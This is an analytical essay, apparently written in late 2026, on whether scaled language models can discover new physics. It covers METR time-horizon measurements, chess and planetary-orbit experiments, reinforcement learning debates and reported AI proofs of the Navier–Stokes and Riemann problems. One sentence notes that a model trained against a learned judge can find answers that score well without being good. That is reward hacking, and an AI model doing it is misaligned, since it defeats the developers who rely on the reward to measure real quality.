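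METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. The model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve for the probability of success against task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

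By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its suite contained too few tasks that long. The uncertainty was already large before then. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added harder tasks and estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models, doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year.

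The exact rate depends on the tasks. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR revised its suite in January 2026, though the models had not changed. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. *How to game the METR plot* points out that one decisive range of task lengths contained only 14 tasks, many of them cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises of the kind developers deliberately train on. One or two extra successes could move a model's horizon considerably.

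Critics also often object to the 50% threshold. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus argued that it is too low because people who depend on a system need it to be right far more often. In an example from METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. This makes it much more useful than the 50% figure suggests to a user who knows which tasks fall into each group, and less useful to one who doesn't.

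The most serious doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticised the small and unrepresentative group of people whose times METR used, and reviewed the differences from real work that METR itself had listed. A program scores every task, few tasks penalise mistakes, and none involves interacting with other agents. METR adds that the professionals it hired were new to each task, so their times show how long a newcomer takes rather than someone who already knows the code.

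Data from inside the laboratories gives some idea of the size of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The task length at which they succeed half the time is therefore about two hours, compared with 27 hours in METR's estimate. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used an 80% success threshold and got about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The 16 minutes and the two hours are consistent because success in OpenAI's data falls slowly as tasks get longer. Naam concludes that the benchmarks are badly misleading about real work. He is right that agents do much worse on real work than on benchmarks, but they are improving fast, since OpenAI's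 success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

Tasks that call for judgement are probably the most relevant to discovering new physics. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't check the answers to either task, or the choice of which physics problem to work on.

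### Scale or method

Both measures apply to finished systems. A new system usually has more parameters and data than the last one, but also more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and a better harness, so a higher score alone cannot show which change was responsible. Marcus credits much of the recent progress on METR's graph to symbolic tools such as code interpreters, but the graph is equally compatible with larger models being the main cause.

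Even the history of pure pretraining has this problem. Chinchilla beat Gopher with no extra computation, by dividing the compute budget differently between model size and training data. Someone who plots ability against date would see a better model and might well attribute the improvement to scale.

Epoch AI dates the acceleration of its index to April 2024 and says this roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also takes computation, and developers have been scaling it up. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, attributes the faster trend to this scaling. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can no longer grow faster than the total. METR's November figures do not yet show this slowdown.

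METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with access that outsiders normally lack. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. This is good evidence that methods matter, but it concerns only the acceleration, and steady growth in computation may still account for much of the underlying progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so nobody else can check the reasoning. Naam cites two economists,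 Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the speed-up.

A clear answer would require an experiment like the one behind the Chinchilla formula. Researchers would train models of many sizes with the same method, then models of the same size with several methods, and score them all on difficult tasks as well as loss. Only a handful of companies could afford to do this at the frontier, and they have little reason to publish the result.

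### What AI researchers expected in March 2025

Critics of scaling often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the survey, 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The AAAI (2025) survey had 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students. Two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied systems, so the 76% may be based on answers from roughly 200 people who were interested enough in AGI to respond.

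Such a sample probably leans towards scepticism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are very optimistic about present techniques are more likely to work for the companies betting on them. The same selection makes the companies' staff too optimistic, and they also have money at stake, as the computer scientist Kristian Kersting pointed out in the same article.

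The question was broader than many retellings suggest. "Current AI approaches" covers more than language models and pretraining, so the answers apply to the full set of methods in use in early 2025, when reasoning models were a few months old. A respondent may have thought that scaling those approaches would fail, and that AGI would need much more reinforcement learning or better ways of managing memory. Systems that have both do not prove that respondent wrong.

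The reasons for the scepticism are easier to check than the prediction. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists shortcomings that the accompanying expert panel identified, including weak long-term planning, no continual learning and no structured memory of past events. The criticism of planning is less accurate now, at least for software, where the best models went from tasks of about an hour to tasks of about a day in under two years. The leading public models still lack continual learning.

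## Whether a model that predicts well has learned the underlying law

Altman's doubt about copying human text is an instance of the more general argument that an imitator cannot do better than the people it imitates. Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, including their mistakes.

Sutskever had rejected this argument in March 2023, eight months before Altman spoke in Cambridge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether next-token prediction could match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever replied that predicting text well enough requires understanding the reality that produced it. For example, a model could guess the last line of a calculation from which digits are common, but it will guess far better if it does the calculation. Sutskever also suggested asking a capable model what a person of great insight would do. Even if no such person exists, the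 model may be able to extrapolate from ordinary people. He still doubted that prediction alone would produce AGI, and expected the eventual system to combine prediction with older ideas.

### Chess models stronger than their training data

In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the supposed ceiling on chess, where ratings measure skill. They made three training sets from games people had played on the website Lichess in 2023, limited to players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. On each set they trained a 50-million-parameter transformer to predict the game transcripts character by character. The transcripts gave the moves and the result but no ratings, and the models had neither the rules nor a picture of the board. To rate the models, the team had them play 100 games against the chess program Stockfish at each of three difficulty levels.

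The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. Even a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against an opponent rated 1000. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not reach a higher rating than the other two.

The gain depended on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours likely moves. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as the model's probabilities indicate. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose every player finds the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise makes one of six blunders, each 10% of the time. At a temperature of 1, a model that imitates them accurately also plays the best move 40% of the time. Near zero, it plays that move almost every time, as if the players had voted, because their errors are split among six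 moves that are each less common than the best one.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, in their idealised setting, a faithful imitator cannot beat the best of its sources, because its average result is the average of theirs. Surpassing them therefore requires a low temperature, but that is not always enough. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, the model will too, because a low temperature favours the most common move. Shared mistakes may explain why the third model failed. In positions common enough to compare, stronger players' moves varied less, so there was less scattered error to remove. The comparison left out most of the middle game, where positions rarely repeat, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

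Voting also works when each expert is good at a different part of the subject and guesses elsewhere. That case is closer to science, where nobody masters every field. By combining experts' knowledge in this way, a model could become more broadly competent than anyone who wrote its training text.

The ceiling is therefore not strict, but a vote is a poor way to find new physics because it can only select an answer that many experts already favour. In 1904, most physicists would have voted for the ether, the medium they thought carried light. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond those of human experts.

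### Planetary orbits and the law of gravitation

Sutskever's argument is harder to test, because the experimenter must know what produced the data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose planetary motion, where science had already moved from prediction to explanation. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton's law of gravitation explained why. Under that law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The law also applies to problems that don't involve planets. Long before Kepler and Newton, Mayan astronomers accurately forecast events in the sky from recurring cycles, without any mathematical laws, as Shalyt and colleagues point out.

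Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token in simulations of ten million solar systems. The data came to 20 billion tokens, mostly the coordinates of planets at regular intervals. On new solar systems, the model's squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats a planet's last position.

To find out whether the model had got from Kepler to Newton, the team examined its inductive bias, the kind of rule a learner falls back on when it has too little data to settle the matter. Their inductive bias probe works as follows:

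1. List the quantities that determine an orbit in Newtonian mechanics, which are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together they form the state.
2. Make 100 small datasets. Each gives the values of one invented quantity, a simple function of the state, for 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each dataset, which means training it a little further on the new task.
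4. Have every copy predict its quantity for orbits outside its dataset.
5. Check whether orbits with similar states get similar predictions and orbits with different states get different ones. For comparison, do the same with an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state.

The transformer did badly, often giving similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same state.

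The team then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force itself, using about 9,000 solar systems. A planet's orbit barely reveals its own mass, so they included two true force values from every test system, which left distance as the only quantity that varied within a system. They used symbolic regression to look for a formula that fitted the model's predictions, and repeated the search on five samples:

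| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not even contain the distance. With the oracle's predictions, the same search found Newton's law all five times.

These formulas should not be taken too literally, because the search program always returns its best candidate and could use only addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. The transformer was probably not calculating the cosine of a cosine, for example. Still, the table is good evidence that the transformer's force predictions followed no consistent law.

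This is a serious problem for the strong form of Sutskever's argument. A defender can usually reply that a model which missed the law did not predict "well enough." That reply is hard to make here because the model's predictions were close to perfect.

### Why the model did not find Newton's law

One reason the model did not learn Newton's law is that Kepler's laws were enough to predict its data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, so every planet moves on an exact ellipse. Newton's law would have predicted the orbits better than Kepler's laws if the planets had visibly disturbed one another.

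In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found another reason in the way the data represented space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. The model therefore began training with no information about which bins were close together and had to learn this from examples. It learned the distances only roughly, so it could hardly arrive at an inverse-square law, which depends on them.

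Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They used linear probes to look for physical quantities inside these models. A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations, and R² measures the fit, with 1 being perfect. When the model could use 100 past positions, the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could use just two, the R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

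The Keplerian model predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two points. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured the shallower Keplerian description. To get the Newtonian description, the researchers had to restrict the model to two positions, a limit they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's equations.

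*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) cites the orbit experiment as a sign that systems which generalise from data may settle on shortcuts instead of causal laws. The worry is reasonable, but for these orbits the ellipse was a complete and correct description of the motion. *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* (Liu) adds that a good world model need not contain Newton's equations, since people predict the flight of a ball without them. This is true for catching balls, but a physicist wants a law that also covers cases nobody has seen.

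Another objection is that fine-tuning a model to test it damages what the test is supposed to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the model without fine-tuning it. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's estimates of the force had a 0.91 correlation with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the model's own estimates had a correlation of 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's internal signals for speed and distance but left those for mass intact. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

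The researchers are probably right that fine-tuning can destroy information. But narrow data cannot be the whole explanation, because star masses varied in the larger force experiment that produced the five strange formulas. The evidence that the model had learned Newton's law is also weak. The probe's average error was 24.5%, and the researchers chose which layer to probe using the same 50 test sets. Their symbolic regression found a 1/r² term added to a leftover function of distance and mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply the 1/r² term. A correlation of 0.91 does not rule out a Keplerian model, because Liu and colleagues could read the force from their Keplerian model with a slightly higher correlation.

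A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. The inductive bias probe instead tests whether the model uses the information, and Vafa and colleagues defend it on the ground that people adapt these models to new tasks. This matters a great deal for science, because a law is of little use if the model stops applying it when given a new problem.

### Evidence for internal models

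Board games provide better evidence. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported training a transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game played with discs on a 64-square board. The model received only the sequence of moves, yet a probe could recover the state of the board from its activations. When the team altered those activations to represent a different board, the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation because it shows that the model was using its representation of the board to predict moves. The chess models provide similar evidence. Most positions after move 16 were unique in the data, so the models could not have reached a rating of 1500 by memorising positions.

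Vafa and colleagues are more sceptical about Othello. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but its inductive bias towards the true board was poor. When they fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board with the same legal moves as the true one. It had apparently tracked only as much of the board as it needed to find legal moves. They also cite a later analysis of an Othello model that found a collection of rules of thumb rather than one coherent procedure.

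A transformer that had first learned to predict moves in a board game was then trained to report which player had more discs on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer trained on the same task from scratch. What the first model had learned about the board was incomplete, but it helped with a new task.

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained transformers to answer geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data identified each city by a code number and never included its coordinates. A model trained on seven kinds of question still formed a recognisable map of the world. When models were trained on two tasks each, with no task in common, their maps were more alike than those of models trained on one task each. Variety in the training data seems to push models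 towards a shared description of the world behind it.

Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. After fine-tuning on distances, the model could use the new cities only in questions about distance, whereas fine-tuning on angles helped with all seven tasks. The model had the map in both cases. A fine-tuned model's failure therefore doesn't show that it lacked an internal model before fine-tuning, which supports part of what Internò and colleagues say about the orbits.

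IAIFI, an American institute for AI and fundamental physics, describes a study of transformers trained on the motion of oscillators, such as a weight on a spring. The transformers calculated the motion with the matrix exponential, a standard tool physicists use for the same problem. The study's criteria included both causal tests and correlations.

Success at a task is weak evidence of an accurate internal model. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examines three systems that learn to predict the effects of actions, one of them by joint-embedding prediction. Two could control simple simulated devices, such as a pendulum, even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps.

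### From small transformers to frontier systems

The small models are useful mainly as counterexamples. They show that a chess model can outplay the players it imitates, and that a model can predict orbits very well without learning Newton's law. They don't establish how often either happens in models thousands of times larger.

The orbit model differs from language models even more in its training data than in its size. It was trained only on coordinates, whereas the text Sutskever was talking about also contains derivations, arguments and corrections. That text also covers a huge range of tasks, which Park's results suggest should favour general representations over narrow ones. This gives some support to Sutskever's view, but applying results from seven geometry tasks to language models is a large extrapolation.

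Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's position at 450 times and the force at ten of them, and asked it to fill in the missing forces. The prompt described the planet and its sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. The models could have completed each list by dividing a single constant by the squared distance, but most of their answers were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, so they had trouble recognising where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and these models are now more than a year old.

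Repeating the orbit experiment properly on a frontier model would be difficult. Newton's law appears many times in the model's training text, so nobody could tell whether it had inferred the law or remembered it. The model could also use tools to calculate accelerations from the positions and run symbolic regression on them, and so find a formula that its parameters do not contain.

The agent would still have to decide which quantities to put into the search. In the orbit experiments, people made that decision. Vafa and colleagues specified the Newtonian state, and the other two teams knew to look for a force. For an undiscovered law, nobody can say in advance which quantities to include.

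## Reinforcement learning and long reasoning on top of the language model

When Altman said at Cambridge in 2023 that language models needed something more, OpenAI was already using one kind of reinforcement learning. It had trained GPT-4 on people's ratings of the model's answers, which mainly made it more helpful. Developers then began to use much more reinforcement learning, on problems whose answers a program can check. An early result was OpenAI's o1, which came ten months after Altman's talk. Developers also let models reason for longer, make many attempts at once and work together.

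### One round of training

A popular version of the method, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem.
2. A verifier gives each solution a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program calculates each solution's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the group's average.
4. The program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in solutions with a positive advantage more likely, and those in solutions with a negative advantage less likely.

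Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for the advantage of solution i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the solution's reward, r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero.

Suppose the model writes eight solutions and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

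In pretraining on a physics textbook from 1900, a model would have had a higher loss if it predicted a correct law that nobody had discovered yet. In reinforcement learning, the same prediction would receive the full reward if a verifier could recognise it as correct. But the usual reward depends only on the final answer, so it also reinforces lucky guesses and unnecessary steps before a correct answer.

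### Long reasoning, parallel attempts and teams

Longer reasoning also gives a model a chance to notice its mistakes, and the effect can be large. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) looked at problems on which models did better after reinforcement learning when limited to about 4,000 tokens per answer. Within that limit, the models solved 44% of these problems before reinforcement learning and 68% after. With up to 64,000 tokens, the original models solved 80%.

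A developer can also have the model try a problem many times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, called pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%. Repeated attempts are useful only if a verifier can pick out a correct one.

Agents in a team can exchange partial results, so one agent's lemma can become another's starting point. Independent attempts all start from nothing.

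### Whether reinforcement learning creates new ability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to solve new problems. They compared models before and after the training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

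To see how training can have both effects, imagine a model that solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Training raises its success rate on A to 90%, but the habits that help with A reduce its success rate on B to zero. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the original model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

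Yue and colleagues checked that the starting models were not just guessing. One of these models had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard problems it had solved. The starting model also assigned a fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this test used only two problems. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more efficiently but does not give it new ways of reasoning. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

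The best counterexample is *RL Grokking Recipe*, by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025). They invented a programming language for puzzles based on an old computer game about sorting robots, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training text. On one family of puzzles, a model with four billion parameters failed in all 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help because every reward was zero. So the team first rewarded programs for each test they passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 training steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but then it improved suddenly and ended up solving practically all of them. In further experiments, trained models could often handle harder variants and combinations of familiar skills, but did badly when a problem required a qualitatively different approach.

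Later results point both ways:

- Cai and colleagues raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. They used a few worked solutions from a teacher model to get past the problems that gave no reward, so some of the new ability probably came from the teacher.
- *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a model that writes formal specifications for programs. After reinforcement learning it solved 96.3% of the test problems within 256 attempts, compared with 85.7% before. The trained model alone solved 33 problems and the earlier model alone solved one. The gap was still shrinking as the number of attempts grew.
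- Yang compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from getting answers right more consistently. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points.

Longer training does not settle the question either. Sun and colleagues cite a long training run called ProRL that extended what a model could do on letter puzzles. But Yang found that when a later ProRL model was tested on physics at the token limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing more answers within that limit.

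Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than 35 billion parameters, and frontier developers have not published equivalent tests. Both camps may be describing the same process, because a model that becomes more reliable at each step becomes much more likely to complete a long proof.

A starting model that gets each step of a 100-step proof right half the time would complete the proof about once in 10³⁰ attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 99% per step, it would complete the proof in more than a third of attempts, even though the starting model could already produce every step. Yang's data are consistent with this, since about nine in ten of the new steps that a person confirmed in the trained models' solutions also appeared in the starting models' samples. Better use of existing steps can therefore give a model a new ability on long problems, and tests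 with short answers would largely miss it.

### The Navier–Stokes result

Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because nobody has written a solution for a model to copy. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, resists this. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize.

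OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that a singularity can form. The company had been training a new internal model, much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and they assigned teams of agents to all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. On Navier–Stokes, some teams tried to prove that the fluid always stays smooth, while others looked for a singularity.

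Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can produce a singularity with no outside force. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group ran about 10,000 agents at once. It found a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents had started, and Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean.

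The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. The fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. Several terms in the equations become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth and the energy stays finite. Real fluids consist of molecules, so no real vortex reaches infinite speed. The result is about where the equations stop describing real fluids well, and is not a new law of physics.

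The agents on Navier–Stokes wrote about 130 billion tokens, and all the attempts together used about 300 billion. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

The central strategy came from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution, and combined them into a single solution that develops a singularity. By 2023 this had worked for a version of the Euler equations, but only with an irregular force, and the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents overcame that obstacle. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called the two mathematicians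 the heroes of the story.

The official Navier-Stokes problem explicitly includes the case of a smooth force, and Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled that the problem was solved. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* therefore makes a weak objection when it questions whether a singularity in a forced fluid meets the prize's terms and treats OpenAI's decision not to claim the money as a sign of doubt.

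### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year developing the Spanish pair's approach with help from language models. In August they proved that the Euler equations can produce a singularity under a smooth force. Word of their progress had reached OpenAI, so they announced the result earlier than planned, about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

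Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. He also seemed to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have had access to the pair's work with OpenAI's models. Bubeck denied using their prompts or proofs. He said that OpenAI's solution to the Euler problem was completely different, but acknowledged that its Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method. OpenAI recognised the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem. It also said that anonymised data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

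Outsiders cannot settle this, because Lean checks whether a proof is correct, not where its ideas came from. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identified the important question as whether researchers can safely use the laboratories' tools for unpublished work. But even a complete leak would not have given the agents the finished proof, because for Navier–Stokes, Buckmaster and Alpöge had only an unverified argument about an easier version of the problem. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that on 20 November they published a stronger result than OpenAI's.

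### Hundreds of problems and the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to its agents. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%. It counted complete Lean proofs for 42%, while *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported them for 127 problems, or 34%. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of OpenAI's public reasoning models, so huge teams of agents were not essential.

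Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by trying many cases, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many.

Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, after about six weeks of work with an internal version of Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge wrote that he had chosen to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and had found the right place to apply them, and that Claude "far outpaced" him from there.

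The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that, within a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had checked it with several independent programs and certified both the statement and the proof. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reported that others soon cut it to 300,000 lines or fewer. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

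In early December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) judged the best AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems. These results show that a system trained on human text can do more than repeat what the text contains. The systems still relied heavily on published ideas, as human mathematicians do.

### Why mathematics suits this method

A proof checker is fast and very hard to fool, which makes it useful both in training, where it supplies the reward, and in research, where it can find one valid proof among thousands of failures. Until recently, writing a proof in a form that a computer could check was "excruciatingly tedious" (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*). Now models do that work too. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

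The speed of each check matters because training requires so many of them. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, each training step used 48 problems with 16 solutions apiece, so the verifier scored about 345,000 programs over the 450 steps before the sudden improvement. If each check had been a day-long laboratory experiment, a single laboratory running them one at a time would have needed more than 900 years.

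Expensive checks cause the same difficulty. A developer can replace some of them with a simulation, but a simulation based on known physics will mark a correct new law as wrong wherever the law differs from known physics.

Where quality is a matter of judgement, developers can train another model to act as the verifier. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) does this for tasks without exact reference answers. But a learned judge is only an approximation, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, and the model in training can find answers that score well without being good. More training may then make the answers worse.

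Even in mathematics, a checker measures only part of what people value. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems as benchmarks could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. No checker rewards a proof for being illuminating or a question for being interesting. Physicists have to make similar judgements when they choose between principles.

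Training on mathematics carries over to physics to some extent. Yang compared 16 models trained mostly on mathematics with the models they started from, using token limits long enough for the starting models to finish. All 16 became more reliable on physics problems, by about three percentage points on average. But of the solutions they finished, the starting models got 85–91% right on a standard mathematics test and only 21–56% right on physics. A physics solution begins with choosing which principle applies and which effects matter, and if that choice is wrong, careful algebra won't correct it. Yang supplied this setup while training another model, but it did not clearly help the model solve new problems. The models were small and the problems had known answers, but the weakness is in choosing the setup, which is the part of the work that matters most for discovering a law.

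### Whether these systems are scaled language models

The systems that solved these problems are scaled language models if scaling means putting more computation into the same kind of network, whether for predicting text, practising on problems or reasoning at length. On that definition, the people who expected scaling to be enough were right about mathematics, and Altman was too cautious. If scaling means only more pretraining, these systems are not just scaled language models, and Altman was right to expect that something more would be needed.

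The dispute over whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities complicates this. If Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds for frontier models, pretraining supplied the necessary reasoning and reinforcement learning only made it easier to reach. That would support the defenders of pretraining and weaken Altman's claim that copying human text is not enough. If Sun and colleagues' puzzle experiment is the better guide, reinforcement learning created abilities that pretraining had not, and Altman's doubt about copying was justified. But that doubt would then be a poor argument against today's systems, which have the addition he asked for.

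LeCun's version of the 2023 argument is weaker under either definition. He said that scaling models that write one token at a time was giving diminishing returns, and as far as is publicly known, the new systems still write that way. Marcus can point out that they use code and proof checkers, which are symbolic tools. But the final formal check did not produce the idea for the Navier–Stokes proof, because OpenAI's agents found the proof before Astra translated it into Lean.

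OpenAI has not disclosed how much of its internal model's improvement came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning. No laboratory has published a direct test, which would give the pretrained model, with no reinforcement learning, the same tools, number of agents and open problems.

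## AI results in existing physical theories

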